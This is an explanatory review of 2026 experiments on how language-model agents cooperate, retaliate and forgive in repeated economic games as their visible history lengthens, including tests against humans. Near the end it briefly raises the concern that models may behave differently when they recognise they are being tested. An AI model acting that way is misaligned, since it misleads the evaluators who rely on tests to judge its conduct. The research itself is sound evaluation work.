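A longer record can prolong a quarrel even if the agents' rule stays the same. Suppose two agents cooperate when they see no defection, and each toss a coin to decide when they see any. The quarrel ends once both have cooperated in every visible round. This takes four rounds on average if they see one past round, 20 if they see two, and 1,364 if they see five, which is longer than any game in the experiment. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that each act of retaliation stays in the prompt for many rounds and makes further retaliation more likely. GPT-OSS-20B's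 cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell most sharply, from 85% to 36%, when the number of visible rounds rose from three to five.

### What causes the decline

To test whether long prompts impair a model's play regardless of content, the researchers kept 80 rounds in view in the trust game but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. When only the last two rounds were real, cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested. It rose less when more real rounds were left in. The content of the record therefore matters, at least in the trust game, the only game in which they tested this.

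They also paired agents that saw two rounds with agents that saw 80. In the trust game, these mixed pairs cooperated less than pairs in which both agents saw two rounds, and the agent with the longer record cooperated less than its partner, by 28 points for Llama 4 Scout. The result was similar in the public goods game, where all players have the same role. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short record played with two that had long ones, it cooperated 33 points more often than they did. It must also have earned less than they did, because a contribution helps everyone equally but only the contributor pays for it. Shortening one agent's memory may therefore help the group but lower that agent's earnings.

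In another test, the agents gave only their decision, without written reasoning, which often reduced the decline. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 7% with it. But that comparison uses the game that was hardest for each model, and the full results include exceptions. In the prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation earns 200 points a round, GPT-OSS-20B's average fell from 196 to 132 without written reasoning and from 193 to 134 with it. In the public goods game, Gemma contributed almost nothing at most history lengths unless it wrote out its reasoning.

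In the prisoner's dilemma, written reasoning also accounts for much of the defection by agents with no visible history. These agents averaged between 100 and 167 points when they wrote out their reasoning, and between 178 and 200 when they did not. In the trust game, however, most models without a visible history earned little more than they would have from mutual defection, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning.

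Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss of forward-looking reasoning. In 378,000 written explanations, they found that words such as "trust" and "sustain" became rarer as the record grew, while words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common. With 80 visible rounds, the ratio of words about the long term to words about the past and risk was 0.50 in the ten combinations that kept cooperating and 0.34 in the other 18. But an agent that is about to defect has less reason to write about trust, so the wording may reflect the decision rather than cause it.

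To test the direction of causation, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on explanations from the public goods game chosen for their forward-looking language. The next table shows how often the model cooperated when 80 past rounds were visible.

| Game | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
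| Trust game | 34.8% | 100% |

The improvement carried over to three games not in the training data that used different labels for the cooperative action, so the model had learned more than to repeat a label. But at some history lengths, 12% to 25% of traveler's dilemma runs still collapsed into defection.

The selected explanations ended in cooperation 98% of the time, so the model may have learned a general habit of cooperating. Liu and colleagues say their design reduces this possibility but does not eliminate it. Because copies of the model nearly always cooperate with each other, their games also cannot show whether the tuned model would still retaliate against a defector. If it would not, fine-tuning has produced a player that always cooperates, which any partner can exploit.

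### Reciprocity or imitation

These results have two possible explanations. The agents may be reciprocating, defecting because their partner did. Or they may be imitating the text in their prompt, since language models are trained to continue text and a prompt full of defections may lead to another one.

The replaced histories do not show whether an agent is reciprocating or imitating, because a reciprocator and an imitator should both cooperate after seeing 78 rounds of mutual cooperation. Games between copies do not show this either, because the two players usually make the same move, and when they do, repeating one's own last move looks the same as copying the partner's.

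In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma cooperated 3% of the time when it could never see past rounds and 100% of the time when it could see one. This counts against pure imitation, because the 100% includes the first round, when there was no past to copy. Some other part of the prompt must have changed Gemma's opening move, perhaps the description of what the agents would be able to see.

Better evidence comes from rounds in which the two players acted differently. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described the last round to each model and asked for its next move, rather than inferring its rule from games. They did this 50 times for each possible outcome. They called the actions L and R, used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and told the model not to explain its choice. All five models cooperated every time after mutual cooperation.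 The table shows how many times out of 50 they cooperated after only one player had defected.

| Model | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Closest known rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger, one-round version |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 27 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
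| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 49 | Generous tit-for-tat |

Forgiver defects only if its partner alone defected in the last round. A model that repeated its own last move would have cooperated after its partner alone defected and defected after mutual defection, but none did. Only GPT-4o consistently defected in both cases, as a model would if it defected whenever it saw a defection. After mutual defection, Gemini cooperated 21 times out of 50 and Claude always cooperated.

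Most of these models therefore distinguish between their own defections and their partner's when they see a single round, which is evidence of reciprocity when the record is short. It is still unclear what happens with long records. Pal and colleagues inferred the models' rules by showing them at most two past rounds, and only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies. A clearer test would give an agent a long record of defections between two strangers. An agent that imitates the record would start to defect, while one that reciprocates would have no reason to punish its own partner.

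When the models could see the last two rounds, four of the five cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, whatever had happened in the round before it. The fifth, Claude, defected if its partner had exploited it two rounds earlier.

### How well the models' rules suit the game

Pal and colleagues also calculated how the inferred rules would score against one another in 15 versions of the experiment. Claude's rule, which was nearly always Forgiver, came first in 12 of them. But Forgiver is weak against a partner that always defects. With the payoffs above, such a partner gets 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, the same as from mutual cooperation. If the game may end after any round, getting the 5 first makes defection the better choice, so a pair of Forgivers is no longer in equilibrium. In the running example, the defector gets 37 and 17 in alternate rounds, and Forgiver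 deters defection if δ is at least 7/13, the same threshold as for win-stay, lose-shift.

Two Forgivers also handle mistakes badly. After one mistake, they take turns exploiting each other, as two tit-for-tat players do, until another mistake ends the cycle. In the running example with a 1% error rate and no discounting, they average about 24.2 points, compared with 29.5 for two win-stay, lose-shift players.

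In theory, agents should be less willing to cooperate when the game is likely to end soon. The researchers told the models that the game would end after each round with a probability of 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. As this probability rose, Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection. Claude and Llama did not adjust. Although Gemini and GPT-5 changed in the direction theory predicts, neither model's rule was an equilibrium at any of these probabilities, while Llama's fixed rule, grim trigger, was an equilibrium at all of them.

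The models responded more to payoffs. As Pal and colleagues raised the gain from defecting, GPT-5 moved from Forgiver to a strategy close to always-defect, and Gemini and GPT-4o moved from win-stay, lose-shift towards grim trigger. Claude kept playing Forgiver until the payoff for mutual defection equalled that for mutual cooperation.

The models also played each other for ten rounds. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, every pair cooperated throughout. When told that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round and the other four models never defected. Defecting in a known last round always earns more, so those four models' cooperation cannot be entirely strategic.

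### Repetition works better than reputation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of supporting cooperation among six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points. The models played the same four games as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but against other models as well as themselves. In the repeated games, they saw the last three rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

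In the reputation games, the models changed partners every round and saw what each new partner had done in its recent games. In a fuller version, they also saw what that partner's earlier partners had done in their own games. Two other arrangements didn't depend on history. Players could hand their decision to a mediator, which chose an action based on how many others had also done so, or they could agree on a contract with payments that depended on their actions. The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

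| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single meeting | 0.07 |
| Repeated meetings with the same partner | 0.59 |
| New partners, partner's own record | 0.32 |
| New partners, fuller record | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all these arrangements except the single meeting, so theory does not explain why reputation did so much worse than repetition. The size of the difference is uncertain because the scores are averages over only four games, with margins of about 0.14 for repetition and for the simpler record.

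In the reputation games, the models defected between 80% and 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, which could be justified punishment. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, which gives an agent little reason to earn a good record. This comparison is imperfect because partners lack a record only in the first round, and by later rounds the agent has met others and may have become more wary. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of reputation decisions and did not give reciprocity as a reason.

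The fuller record did no better than the simple one, although an agent needs the extra information to tell a justified refusal from an unprovoked one. But in the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues, messages about past conduct raised cooperation in every model. This may be because later donors read a judgement instead of working one out from a list of actions, though the advice in those agents' prompts may also have helped.

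Tewolde and colleagues also varied the number of visible rounds from two to four in the prisoner's dilemma. This made no difference when partners stayed together, but reputation worked better with shorter records. Reputation also worked better when the game was more likely to end, the opposite of what theory predicts.

Repeated meetings looked even more effective when the researchers calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that scored best. In this calculation, switching raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.99 in repeated meetings but lowered it from 0.07 to 0.02 in single ones. Competition between models therefore favours cooperative ones if agents can respond to each other's conduct, and otherwise eliminates them.

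### When the partner is a person

People who deal with an AI agent have to guess how it will use the past. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, the running example, each person played seven games. GPT-5.2 saw every earlier round of the current game but nothing from earlier games. Some people could exchange written messages with the model, either once before the game or before every round. Others played and exchanged messages with another person.

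| Partner | Messages | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | 69% |

Without messages, the model opened with cooperation in at least 98% of games, and an estimated 90% of its play fitted tit-for-tat, so cooperating steadily with it was profitable. Yet people cooperated only 49% of the time, and an estimated 40% of them always defected. Cooperation broke down in 64% of these games, and the person defected first in nearly all of them.

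After a defection, the model punished for 2.4 rounds on average, and in about 60% of cases it continued until the game ended. Anwar and Georgalos link this to earlier evidence that language models are unforgiving. But a tit-for-tat player also defects until the end if its partner never cooperates again, so long punishments do not show that the model was unforgiving.

A single exchange of messages raised people's cooperation to 84%, and messages before every round added less than one percentage point. When GPT-5.2's messages included a rule for the game, it was nearly always tit-for-tat or a trigger strategy. A conditional strategy encourages cooperation only if the partner knows about it, and one announcement seems to have been enough. The sessions without messages took place at a different university from those with messages to the model, but this is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

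When people could exchange messages with their partner before every round, they also appeared to use history differently depending on whether the partner was a person or the model. Against another person, 40% of their play fitted tit-for-tat and 15% fitted always-cooperate. Against the model, none fitted tit-for-tat and 40% fitted always-cooperate. These estimates are weak because the two rules look the same until someone defects, and only 16% of rounds with the model came after a defection.

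### From test games to deployed agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that toy games with current language models cannot provide robust evidence about advanced agents in real settings, partly because the models are very sensitive to wording. Pal and colleagues also found this sensitivity when they added a single sentence to their prompt. "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defect almost unconditionally, while "Be a saint" made four of the five models always cooperate. An operator's instructions could therefore matter more than how much history the agent sees.

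The games are also simple, and models have probably seen them in training. The six models in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in training data. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, five of the seven models cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma with 80 visible rounds, but only one kept cooperating in the trust game. Testing only the prisoner's dilemma would have missed most of the decline in cooperation.

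The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that current models are not very strategic, so their cooperation may reflect incompetence and could disappear as they improve. The four models that cooperated in a known last round fit this description. The objection applies less to the newer models in *CoopEval*, which defected in single meetings, cooperated much more in repeated ones, and often justified their choices by their own payoff. The foundation also worries that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Neutral labels such as L and R make a test harder to recognise, but a model may still identify the game from its payoffs.

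Even without these problems, the results would be hard to apply to current agents. The newest models in the four experiments, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from 2025, and the test with the longest records used only open-weight models playing against copies of themselves. A deployed agent will also meet other companies' agents and may work from a summary instead of a full transcript. Liu and colleagues suggest studying summaries and selective forgetting.

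The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes measuring separate properties of an agent, such as how well it judges whether others are trustworthy and how easily they can exploit it, across many different tasks. Simulated games would then test predictions based on those properties. To test how an agent uses history, a developer could take a record of the agent's real work, insert the same broken promise at different points, and vary who broke it and whether the other side had broken one first. The agent's next decisions would show how long it holds a breach against a partner and whether it distinguishes retaliation from an unprovoked breach.
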